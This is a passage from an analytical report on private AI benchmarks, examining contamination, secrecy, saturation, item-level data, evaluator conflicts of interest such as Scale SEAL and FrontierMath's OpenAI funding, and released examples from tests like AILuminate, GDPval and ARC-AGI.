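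The other study, *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) by Jacob Haimes and colleagues, made such checks into a formal procedure. The team wrote what it called a "retro-holdout", a held-out set created after the fact, for the misconceptions category of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. The new items had to pass four tests:

- Models from before TruthfulQA's release had to find the two sets about equally difficult.
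- A comparison of embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, had to find no more difference between the sets than chance would produce.
- A program trained to tell old items from new ones had to do no better than guessing.
- People had to be unable to pick out the new items.

The four tests catch different problems. For example, new items could have the right difficulty but recognizably different phrasing, and a model might do worse because the style is unfamiliar. But passing only means that nobody detected a difference, and small differences are hard to detect in small sets.

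Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 models, and some scored up to 16 percentage points higher on the public items. The misconceptions category has only about 100 questions, so the difference between two scores can have a standard error of around seven points. A 16-point gap is fairly good evidence that public scores were inflated, even as the largest of 20, but it is a poor estimate of how much.

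### The economic argument for opacity

Hiding a test may also change what developers choose to work on. Truong and colleagues support this idea with models from economics and computer science that were not written about AI benchmarks. Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg (2020) study people who can change their features, at a cost, to get a better result from a classifier. For instance, a loan applicant might move money between accounts to look richer. Braverman and Garg show that a classifier needs some randomness to maximize its efficiency, defined as its accuracy minus what people spend on these changes. The equivalent for a benchmark is a hidden set that changes, so the same model could score differently next time.

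This is a better argument for drawing fresh items than for secrecy alone. A developer who submits the same model twice to a fixed hidden set will get about the same score, so the first result removes most of the uncertainty. Braverman and Garg themselves thought relying on a secret classifier was impractical, because some information would leak over time.

Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018) look at hidden weights instead. Suppose a tester scores coding and legal work, and announces that one will count for 80% of the total and the other for 20%, without saying which is which. A cautious developer will then work on both. In their model, hiding the weights can produce better results than any scheme with known weights if the developer knows more than the tester about which task it can improve more easily, and if it is risk-averse, meaning it prefers a guaranteed result to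 a gamble with the same average. Not every developer is risk-averse. A start-up that needs a headline to attract investors may prefer to gamble by working only on coding, especially if it can keep a bad result to itself.

Hiding the weights also makes the score less useful to readers, because a buyer needs them to judge coverage. The tester could publish the weights after the test, but would then need new ones for the next round.

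Other theoretical models that Truong and colleagues cite suggest that secrecy has drawbacks. In one, hiding a classifier makes it less accurate, particularly when its maker doesn't know what people believe about it. In another, people who can pool their results learn more about a hidden rule than those who can't. Similarly, a large developer that has had dozens of AI models tested would know more about a private benchmark than a newcomer. The tester should want developers to know what counts toward the score if their work to raise it makes their models better at the whole domain. Secrecy helps when that work would otherwise only raise the score.

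### Whether private benchmarks last longer

If secrecy blocks easy ways of raising a score, private benchmarks might stay useful for longer. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested this as one of six hypotheses about saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best models. They collected benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers and from highly cited papers, kept those with clear protocols and usable leaderboards, and added some to fill gaps, for a total of 60 text-based benchmarks.

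Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models on a leaderboard with the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five scores are too close to tell apart. On Math-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, the top five scores ranged from 98.2% to 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92, or "very high" saturation. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The index was about the same for public and private benchmarks, and a regression on many properties showed no reliable effect of privacy. Age and the number of test items had the most consistent effects. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark makers shouldn't rely on private test sets alone to prevent saturation.

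That advice is sensible, but the evidence about privacy is thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, a simple count of saturated benchmarks couldn't have shown a benefit at the usual 5% level. If 29 of the 60 are saturated and privacy makes no difference, four benchmarks picked at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. The study also can't show whether private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones, because it measures how close the top scores are in only one snapshot of each leaderboard.

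The absolute levels also depend on a debatable choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its number of items, so Math-500 counts as a test of about 22 items. With all 500 items, its index would be about 0.14, which they would label "low". The order of the benchmarks depends much less on this choice, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions.

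Even a large and careful study with the same result wouldn't show that secrecy had failed. If the best models all score 98% on a hidden test because they can do nearly everything in its domain, the test has measured them correctly and its makers need a harder one. Akhtar and colleagues make a similar point when they call saturation neutral in itself. Scores of 98% on the hidden items and 85% on fresh items of the same kind and difficulty would count against secrecy. GSM1k allowed that comparison for a public test. The saturation index doesn't include scores on fresh items, so it can't distinguish real progress from overfitting.

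A third possibility lies between these two. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores may converge on a private test once its general character becomes widely known. Developers can then produce thousands of training problems of the same type without any leak. Training on these brings real progress on that type of problem, but if the benchmark covers only a narrow part of its domain, the score will rise faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. Covering more of the domain would do more to prevent this than secrecy, which does little.

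### Items that reach the provider

All of this assumes that the questions are secret, but the developer of a commercial model usually receives them during testing, as with ARC-AGI's semi-private set. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, where a student may remember a few questions but can't leave with the whole test. They conclude that AI benchmarks need stricter secrecy than exams for people. Sealed hardware that neither side can inspect is one possible remedy.

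The answer key normally stays with the tester, which helps a little. But a developer who has the questions could work out many of the answers, or write similar problems for training. An accidental leak is probably less serious than deliberate training on the questions. In the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, a few stray copies barely changed the scores of small models, but a developer who wanted to cheat could repeat the questions as often as necessary. The first model that a tester sends the questions to can't have learned them this way, so the risk applies to later models from the same company.

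Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to commercial providers too. They believed that providers don't usually train on such data, but they also kept back a small number of finished problems and never sent them to anyone. If a later model does much better on the problems sent through the API than on the ones kept back, a leak is the likely explanation. With so few problems in reserve, though, this comparison could reveal only a large leak.

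## Coverage gaps, faulty tasks and conflicts of interest that secrecy can hide

A tester who withholds items from developers normally withholds them from everyone else too. Buyers and researchers then can't check whether the items cover the domain, whether the answer key is right, or whether the mix of tasks suits one of the tester's customers. Often they see little more than the total score.

### What a total says about one type of task

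A total score limits how well or badly a model can have done on one type of task, provided that outsiders know what share of the items that type makes up. Call this share w, the model's success rate on that type p, its success rate on all the other items q, and the total S. Then

S = wp + (1 − w)q

An outsider who knows S and w still doesn't know q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the model got everything else right (q = 1), this type contributed as little as possible to the total. If it got everything else wrong (q = 0), the whole total came from this type. Solving for p in each case, and remembering that p must also lie between 0 and 1, gives

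max(0, (S − (1 − w)) / w) ≤ p ≤ min(1, S / w)

Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverley Davis published these bounds in 1953 to limit how common a trait could be within a group when a district's figures give only the share of residents who belong to the group and the share who have the trait. *A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) points out that the bounds need no assumptions and extends them to quantities that can take any value between 0 and 1, which would include items with partial credit.

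The table shows the possible success rates on one type of task for two different totals.

| Share of the items | Total of 42% | Total of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 27.5% to 52.5% | 93.75% to 100% |
| 50% | 0% to 84% | 90% to 100% |
| 20% | 0% to 100% | 75% to 100% |
| 5% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

In the earlier software example, Model A scored 42% overall and 90% on bug fixes, which made up 20% of the benchmark. A reader who knew only the total and that share would have learned nothing about A's score on bug fixes, which could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%. Very high totals are more informative because they leave little room for failure, but a model can score 95% overall and still fail every item of a type that makes up 5% of the benchmark.

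If the tester doesn't disclose what share of the tasks belong to a given type, outsiders can't put a bound on the success rate for that type. With a total score of 42%, a type that makes up 42% or less of the tasks could have any success rate from 0 to 100%. The tester can fix this without revealing any test items by publishing each type's share or, better, its success rate.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's score on each type of task by combining its scores on two tests. Suppose a model scores 42% on a test where 80% of the tasks are bug fixes, and 60% on a test where 20% are. Solving the two equations gives 36% for bug fixes and 66% for everything else. This method is called ecological regression, and Goodman proposed it in the same year as Duncan and Davis's bounds. Unlike the bounds, it assumes that each type of task is equally hard in both tests, which outsiders can't check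 if either test is hidden.

### What item-level data add

Item-level data are the record of each item, each model's response to it and the score given. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should publish this record by default. To show how such data are useful, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items.

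One of their examples is Task 15 of the bAbI benchmark, a set of basic deduction problems. A typical item includes the statements that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain which items models tend to get right or wrong together. They sorted the items into three groups according to the top three dimensions.

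The groups turned out to depend on which animal was the answer. One contained only items with the answer "sheep". Another was almost entirely "wolf", and the third almost entirely "mouse" or "cat". Only nine items broke the pattern. (The published counts add up to 1,021 items, although the text says 1,000, but this hardly matters for a pattern so strong.)

If the models had differed only in their skill at deduction, the animal shouldn't have mattered. But some models apparently tended to choose particular animals, perhaps because a wolf is a plausible thing to fear, so the gap between two models' totals partly reflects these tendencies. This doesn't show that the models couldn't deduce at all, and the researchers describe only a potential misalignment between the test and its purpose. Someone who read all the questions would probably have missed the problem, since each one is a sound deduction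 puzzle. The pattern appears only when the answers are compared with the results of many models.

The researchers also looked for items that fail to separate strong models from weak ones. For each item, they calculated the correlation, across models, between the score on that item and the total score on all the others. On a good item, the correlation is high because models that do well elsewhere usually succeed, and one MMLU item reached 0.84. A correlation near zero means that success on the item barely predicts success on the rest. A negative correlation means that stronger models do worse on the item. A wrong answer key could cause this, because strong models work out the right answer and lose the point, while weaker models sometimes give the wrong answer that the key marks as correct.

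They applied this method to 567 items from MMLU, using 66 older models, and to 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, using 72 newer ones. MMLU-Pro had a smaller proportion of weak items, as its makers intended, though its expert reviewers had missed some. The comparison is uncertain because the two sets of models differed. The MMLU-Pro estimates changed little when the researchers drew other samples from a pool of 122 models.

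A low correlation is a reason to look at an item again, but it doesn't prove the item is faulty. An item that every model gets right doesn't distinguish between models, but it may still be sound. An item from a rare type of task may also correlate weakly with the rest because it measures something different. A tester who automatically removed such items could make a benchmark look more consistent while reducing its coverage.

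Item-level data can also show how well a benchmark's published categories capture the differences between models. In MMLU-Pro, the main differences seemed to follow kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation or recall of facts, more than school subjects. Items within psychology or physics varied widely. GPT-5 drafted the labels for these kinds of thinking and the researchers revised them, so the interpretation is tentative. If it is right, a buyer who learns that a fifth of a hidden test is physics still doesn't know how much of it is calculation.

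A private tester could publish the score on every item but identify the items only by number. Outsiders could then calculate the correlations and find the three groups in the deduction test, but they couldn't discover that the groups corresponded to animals. These scores would also help developers tune their models. On a yes/no test, a developer who can match the numbers to the questions could recover the whole answer key from one submission. Full item-level data are therefore safer to publish once the tester has retired the items, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* lists release after an embargo among its answers to the worry about contamination.

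### Evaluators who also sell training data

Scale AI launched its SEAL leaderboards in May 2024. Its announcement, *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), described the company as a third-party evaluator and promised neutral rankings from private datasets "that can't be gamed". To guard against leaks, a model qualifies by default only if its developer has never had a model tested on those prompts. Scale may make exceptions for major launches, but it grays out these entries and notes the risk of overfitting. Scale also said it planned to have outside organizations help review its work.

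These precautions protect the test from developers, but outsiders also have to consider Scale's own interests. Scale funds and builds the tests, and it sells training data to companies whose models it ranks. Meta, which also develops AI models, has since become a large shareholder. It agreed in June 2025 to buy a 49% non-voting stake, according to the encyclopedia entry *Scale AI*.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) argues that a company in this double role has an incentive to design tests that show off its clients' strengths. It could do this without writing any unfair questions. In the software example, the choice of shares alone turned Model B's three-point deficit into a 16-point lead. Nobody outside the company could spot this if it kept the shares secret.

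Bansal and Maini also describe how bias can arise without bad intent. A company's test prompts may resemble the prompts it sells for training. The people who write training answers may also judge test answers, and so prefer models that have learned their style.

Bansal and Maini simulated the second possibility with two imaginary companies, using GPT-4o as the staff of one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the staff of the other. They had each model write answers to 10,000 instructions, then trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies responded to 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude judged which response was better. The judges had no part in choosing the queries, and the training data contained no inside information about the test.

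| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Each judge rated the model trained on that judge's answers more favorably than the other judge did. The difference is 93 votes, or 11.6 percentage points, which is far more than chance would normally produce. Changing the judge moved each model's Elo rating by 44 points.

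Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" for each judge, 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the difference may reflect how the two judges work. But both figures come from the same 93 votes, divided by different totals, so the experiment can't show how much each judge contributed to the gap. GPT-4o split its votes almost evenly, so perhaps it was neutral and only Claude was biased. Or the model trained on Claude's answers may have been somewhat better, with each judge favoring the model trained on its own answers.

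A simulation with two language models can show that this kind of bias is possible when everyone acts in good faith, but not how large it is at a real company. Each simulated company had a single "employee" with one consistent style, whereas a real one employs many people who disagree. A real developer also mixes data from several sources, which would weaken the influence of any one supplier's preferences. But the simulation left out overlapping prompts and financial pressure, which could make the real bias larger.

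The risk also depends on how a test is graded. SEAL's first math leaderboard used GSM1k, whose answers are numbers, so a judge's taste has little effect on the scores. Taste matters more when people rate how well a model followed instructions, and it matters most in SEAL Showdown, a later ranking. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes that ranking as relying on votes from contributors in more than 100 countries. Readers would want to know whether any of the voters also write training data.

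Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties to developers. They also suggest barriers between the evaluation and data businesses, like those that financial firms must keep between divisions with conflicting interests. Disclosure would help readers identify which rankings to treat with more caution, though it wouldn't remove bias. Evaluators could do it without revealing anything about the test items.

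### FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over a private benchmark's funding concerns FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, announced it in November 2024 and kept the problems unpublished. Earlier models had solved fewer than 2% of them. In December, OpenAI said its new model o3 had solved about 25% (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*).

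On the day of the o3 announcement, Epoch first publicly mentioned OpenAI's role by adding a line to its paper thanking the company for its support. The following month, a contractor for Epoch complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the people who worked on the benchmark hadn't known about the funding. The mathematicians had signed nondisclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email, so many assumed that no AI company would see their work.

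Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, but would not receive the solutions to a held-out set of 50. Epoch was free to test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly before the o3 launch. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

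Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Even without training on the problems, a developer that has the questions and answers can tune a model to the test by scoring every experimental version in-house. Several commenters on the LessWrong post raised this concern. OpenAI's competitors did not have the same access. None of this shows that OpenAI tuned o3 to the test, and Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was legitimate.

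The held-out set was less reassuring at the time than Besiroglu's apology implied. Besiroglu wrote as if the set already existed, but Glazer said Epoch was still developing it and couldn't vouch for the 25% until it ran its own tests.

Epoch later became much more open about access. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* said that OpenAI had all 290 problems in the three lower tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI also had 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, with their solutions. Epoch also published separate scores for the held-out problems, as it had for an earlier model in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

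| | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |

Epoch found no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro results, and neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences was statistically significant. But the comparison is too weak to rule out a substantial advantage. In the lower tiers, the ten-point difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to 25 points. OpenAI had the questions for all of these problems, so the comparison can only measure the effect of also having the solutions.

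The Tier 4 results have a different weakness. Both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Access to the other problems is unlikely to have made the models worse at them, so the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide an advantage from access. A better check would compare OpenAI's models with models from Google or Anthropic, which have access to neither group. If OpenAI's models did better relative to theirs on the problems OpenAI holds than on the held-out ones, that would be reason to suspect that access helped.

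Many FrontierMath problems also had errors. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found that it had wrongly denied several OpenAI models credit on two Tier 4 problems. An AI-assisted review later flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch released a corrected version on June 12. It had fixed 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in all, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

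The scores for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro predate this correction. If, for example, a third of the answer keys were wrong and no correct solution matched them, a perfect model would score 67%, and a model that scored 50% would have solved three-quarters of the problems with correct keys. The actual effect depends on what was wrong with each problem.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, but some take a specialist days to solve, so checking them would be difficult even if they were public. Secrecy didn't cause the errors, but it prevented most of the mathematicians who might have caught them from seeing the problems. GSM8k is public, so anyone can look for mistakes in it, and researchers have produced a cleaned-up version.

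### When trust in the tester is enough

People rely on many tests that they can't inspect. A college admissions officer doesn't read the SAT questions before accepting a score, and few buyers of AI models would study thousands of benchmark items even if they could. If the tester is competent and has no stake in the outcome, publishing the items might expose the benchmark to contamination for the sake of a check that hardly anyone would carry out.

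A few qualified people with access can do much of the checking that the public would do if a test were open. NIST's face recognition tests are the best example. Truong and colleagues say the tests are credible because NIST is a government institute with no commercial interest in the results. Any vendor can enter, and both researchers and the agencies that use the results examine the methods. The SAT also has continual outside review, in which specialists monitor how individual questions perform.

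Independent testing is a good answer to worries about motive. NIST has no customer to please by choosing photographs that suit one company's software. A commercial tester's reputation can also keep it honest, if rigging a test would probably be discovered and lose it customers. But outsiders can judge independence only if they know who paid for the test and who has seen it. Readers who trusted FrontierMath in November 2024 because Epoch was independent did not know either.

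Trust is a much weaker safeguard against honest mistakes. Epoch had nothing to gain from wrong answer keys, and the evaluators in Bansal and Maini's simulation were designed to act in good faith. A neutral tester can also choose a mix of tasks that is sensible in general but wrong for a particular buyer.

Reputation does give a tester a reason to correct its mistakes. Epoch published the details of OpenAI's access and overhauled its benchmark, though it didn't release the corrected problems until 19 months after the launch. Truong and colleagues leave open whether published methods and outside oversight can make up for the fact that nobody can reproduce SEAL's results. Scale lacks NIST's independence, so its rankings depend more on outside oversight. Outside reviewers would need the models' responses as well as the questions, or they could miss a flaw like the one in the deduction test.

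## What released examples and test specifications show about hidden tasks

Few outsiders will get that kind of access, but most testers publish something about a hidden test, such as a written description, sample questions, a practice set or old questions. How much an outsider can learn from this material depends partly on how much the tester releases, but more on how the tester chose it.

### Written specifications

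A specification lists the types of task in a test and the share of each, without revealing any questions. The College Board, which owns the SAT, keeps its live questions secret, but Truong and colleagues note that it publishes detailed specifications and validation studies. The math section of the current digital SAT is about 35% algebra, 35% advanced math, 15% problem solving and data analysis, and 15% geometry and trigonometry. A teacher can compare these shares with a syllabus. The formula for coverage error uses the same kind of shares for a benchmark, so anyone who knows the shares in their own domain can see how far the test's shares differ from their own.

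AILuminate tests whether chatbots give hazardous answers. It was made by MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks. *AILuminate* (2025) lists twelve hazard categories, such as violent crimes, hate and privacy, with 1,000 prompts for each in the official test. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful. Others imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher, but none imitates an expert attacker. A company that runs a homework helper can see that defamation counts as much toward the overall grade as suicide and self-harm. It probably wants a different balance, so it can look at the separate grade for each category.

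Labels like these are still broad. A "contracts" item might require a model to draft a merger agreement or to find a date in a lease. Outsiders also have to trust that the tester labeled the items correctly.

### Illustrative examples

A few examples can show what a label means. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a private test of grammar and translation in 30 languages. In the grammar part, a model reads a sentence and decides whether it contains an error. Each language has 100 secret sentences, half of them with errors, and the team also releases 10 to 20 examples per language. One Finnish example means "We were supposed to go to Thailand" but has the wrong ending on the word for Thailand. This example gives a reader a good idea of the format and the kind of knowledge tested.

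The examples are a poorer guide to the test's difficulty. Linguists wrote sentences to fool language models, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of five chosen models misjudged it. After the linguists checked one another's work, each language had roughly 110 to 140 valid candidates. The team put the hardest 100 in the test, with small adjustments to balance sentence length, and took the public examples from sentences it had left out. Every sentence in the test had fooled at least two of the five models, but only 35% of the valid error-free sentences in the leftover pool had. Some leftovers are hard too, including the four printed in the paper, which all contain errors and each fooled three or four of the models.

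Selecting test items for difficulty can greatly lower scores. M-GATE reports grammar scores on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36 on the secret sentences, but 0.94 on a sample of valid sentences that the team hadn't selected for difficulty. GPT-5.5 scored 0.18 and 0.90. An ordinary sentence would therefore be a very misleading example of this test, though these gaps don't measure how much easier the public examples are.

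Readers know this because Burkert and colleagues published their selection rule, which is more informative here than the examples. The rule also explains why the five models used for the selection are at the bottom of the grammar ranking. However, the linguists didn't work from fixed categories of error, so there is no breakdown of the test by category. A reader can't tell how much of the Finnish test is about word endings, and 10 to 20 leftover examples aren't enough to show it.

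### What a random sample can rule out

A random sample can settle such questions, within limits. Suppose a type of task makes up a share s of a large hidden test, and the tester publishes n items drawn at random. The chance that a single item is of some other type is 1 − s, so the chance that the whole sample misses the type is (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for s gives

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

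If a sample of released examples contains no items of a given type, an outsider can say with 95% confidence that the type makes up at most 13.9% of the hidden tasks for a sample of 20 items, or 1.5% for a sample of 200. If the type does appear, the sample gives a range of plausible shares, which also narrows as the sample grows.

| Random items published | Upper limit for a type that never appears | Range for a type that makes up 30% of the sample |
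|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 7% to 65% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 12% to 54% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 24% to 37% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 27% to 33% |

These limits hold even for types of task the tester never labeled. For example, the law firm could count how many sample items involve leases or need a calculator.

Hand-picked examples don't support such a limit. If court filings make up 30% of a legal test, a random sample of 20 items will contain none only about once in 1,250 draws, but a tester who picks 20 attractive questions about contracts will always leave them out. Drawing at random isn't enough if the tester can draw again. When court filings make up 10% of the test, about one random sample in eight contains none, so a tester who wanted to hide them would soon get such a sample. Outsiders therefore need some assurance that the tester drew only once.

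MLCommons publishes 1,200 AILuminate prompts, which would give the limit in the last row of the table. Its web page *Technical Users* describes them as a 10% random sample of the official test, but the paper *AILuminate* describes them as a tenth of a separate practice set. The discrepancy hardly affects the statistics, because MLCommons drew both sets at random from the same pool of prompts. It does matter for contamination, because if the web page is right, a tenth of the official prompts are public. The paper's version is more plausible, since MLCommons lists the official prompts as confidential.

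### GDPval's open tasks

GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work, in which experts compare a model's output with a human professional's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. OpenAI has published the prompts and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation.

The paper gives summary statistics for the open tasks and for the full set, which includes the open tasks. Comparing the two columns therefore partly compares the open tasks with themselves. Subtracting the open tasks from the total gives averages for the 1,100 hidden ones.

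| Average | 220 open tasks | 1,100 hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.18 |
| Representativeness (1 to 5) | 4.50 | 4.42 |
| Quality (1 to 5) | 4.47 | 4.57 |
| Hours for an expert to complete | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Value of the work | $398 | $390 |

The open and hidden tasks look similar. Chance could easily produce the difference in hours, because a few tasks take far longer than the rest (up to 100 hours among the open tasks and 605 among the hidden ones). The open tasks are rated only a tenth of a point lower for quality, but that is almost four standard errors, which a random draw would rarely produce. OpenAI may not have chosen the open tasks entirely at random, or reviewers may have looked at them more closely afterward.

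Similar averages don't guarantee a similar mix of tasks, and five tasks are very few for judging one occupation. Lawyers are one of the 44 occupations. Even if OpenAI drew the five open legal tasks at random, a kind of legal work missing from those five could make up as many as 12 of the 25 hidden ones, at the same 95% confidence.

The match between the open and hidden tasks matters little for the paper's headline results, because those come from the open tasks alone. For example, experts judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work on the open tasks to be as good as the human professional's or better, and anyone can read the prompts for those tasks. The hidden tasks would be most useful for checking later models, which may have trained on the open ones.

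Outsiders have already used the open tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) presents 83 new tasks, from the data company Snorkel AI, covering 36 occupations that GDPval lacks. It also estimates that an expert takes a median of 2.34 hours to complete one of GDPval's open tasks, whereas Patwardhan and colleagues give a median of 5 hours. The estimates may rest on different assumptions about the expert, but nobody outside OpenAI could have questioned the original if all the tasks had been secret.

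### Matched practice sets

A tester can go further and release a whole practice set that is meant to be equivalent to the hidden one. AILuminate has the best design for this because MLCommons drew 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official prompts at random from one pool. It still gives the same numbers for each language. Because the prompts were assigned at random, the two sets differ only by chance, even in ways nobody thought to measure.

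It also makes overfitting easy to spot if the same system grades both sets of prompts. If a chatbot gives hazardous answers to 5% of prompts, chance would typically produce a difference of only 0.3 percentage points between its practice and official results. A chatbot that did a full point worse on the official prompts would very likely have been tuned to the practice ones. But the official test uses a private group of AI models as graders, while the offline practice test uses an openly available one. MLCommons expects the two to give broadly the same results but offers no figures. An online practice test does use the private graders, but developers may not publish its results under the MLCommons name, so outsiders will rarely see both scores.

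The ARC Prize Foundation matched its sets in a different way. In ARC-AGI-1, the public evaluation puzzles turned out to be easier than the private ones, which made scores on the two hard to compare. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation therefore measured difficulty directly. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe how more than 400 people tried the candidate puzzles. The foundation then divided the puzzles into a public evaluation set and two hidden sets, so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. Each of these sets has 120 puzzles. (The easier training puzzles are separate. There are 1,000 of them according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), rather than the 400 listed in *ARC Prize 2025*.)

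This matching is weaker than AILuminate's because it covers only difficulty for people. Two sets can be equally hard for people but contain different kinds of puzzle. They can also be unequally hard for a model that has trained on the older puzzles, which stayed public while new ones went mainly to the hidden sets. The studies that wrote new items for GSM8K and TruthfulQA therefore checked more than difficulty. Also, only 2 to 10 people attempted each puzzle, so the true averages may differ by more than the measured point.

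One solver's results are consistent with the public and semi-private ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets being similarly difficult. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports scores of 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set. However, each set has only 120 puzzles, so the three-point difference has a standard error of between five and six points. For this solver, the public set could be several points harder than the semi-private set or more than ten points easier. The semi-private run also had to use services that agreed not to retain the data, which Land says reduced accuracy.

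### Why ARC-AGI-3 gave up on matching

A practice set that shows readers what the hidden tasks are like can also help developers train for them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model generate new puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, the hidden ones are no longer unfamiliar to the model.

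The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly matched numbers to ARC's colors in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the color code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, as expected with a public dataset, but it doesn't show how much that exposure raised the score.

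The foundation deliberately made the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the 110 hidden ones, half of which are semi-private and half fully private. The public games are easier and leave out many of the mechanics in the hidden games. The foundation refuses to put scores on the public games on its official leaderboard, and has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

The 25 released games are not a random sample of the hidden ones, so an outsider who plays them all will learn the format but very little about the mix of hidden games. If they were, a mechanic that appeared in none of them could make up at most 11.3% of the hidden test. The foundation's written rules are more useful. They bar language, numbers and cultural symbols from every game, and they require that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it.

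The foundation's choice makes sense for a benchmark that measures how well models handle unfamiliar problems, because practice on similar problems defeats its purpose. It would make much less sense for the law firm's benchmark, because practice on realistic contract tasks would make a model better at the firm's work.

### New York's law on used test questions

American testing companies faced demands for more disclosure long before AI benchmarks existed. In 1979 New York passed a "truth in testing" law for admissions tests, which let students request the questions, the correct answers and a copy of their own answers after scores came out.

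The companies objected mainly to the cost of replacing every test they disclosed, which would mean higher fees or fewer test dates. They also reused some questions to put scores from different dates on the same scale, and couldn't do this with questions that everyone had seen. The Association of American Medical Colleges, which runs the medical school admissions test, sued, arguing that disclosure violated its copyright. A federal court agreed in 1990, but an appeals court overturned the ruling a year later and sent the case back.

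The SAT continued under the law, and the College Board soon offered disclosure to students in other states too, but only for certain test dates, so that it could keep other versions secret and reuse them. A released version was a complete test built to the same specification as the secret ones, so it was a much better guide to them than a few sample questions.

Disclosure also exposed mistakes. In 1981 a Florida student challenged a question on the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT, about joining two pyramids. The new solid has five faces, because two pairs of faces each line up to form a single flat surface, but the answer key gave seven. The testers raised about 240,000 scores. A specification couldn't have revealed this error, nor could a sample that left out the question.

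The objection about keeping scores on one scale is weaker for AI benchmarks than for student tests. A tester can run the same model on an old test and a new one to see how much harder the new one is, provided the developer still offers that model, whereas a student would learn from the first test. The objection about cost is at least as strong for AI benchmarks. GDPval's tasks had an average of five human reviews each, so replacing all 1,320 tasks would take about 6,600 reviews, in addition to the work of writing the new tasks.

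### Tests that stay sealed until the results are in

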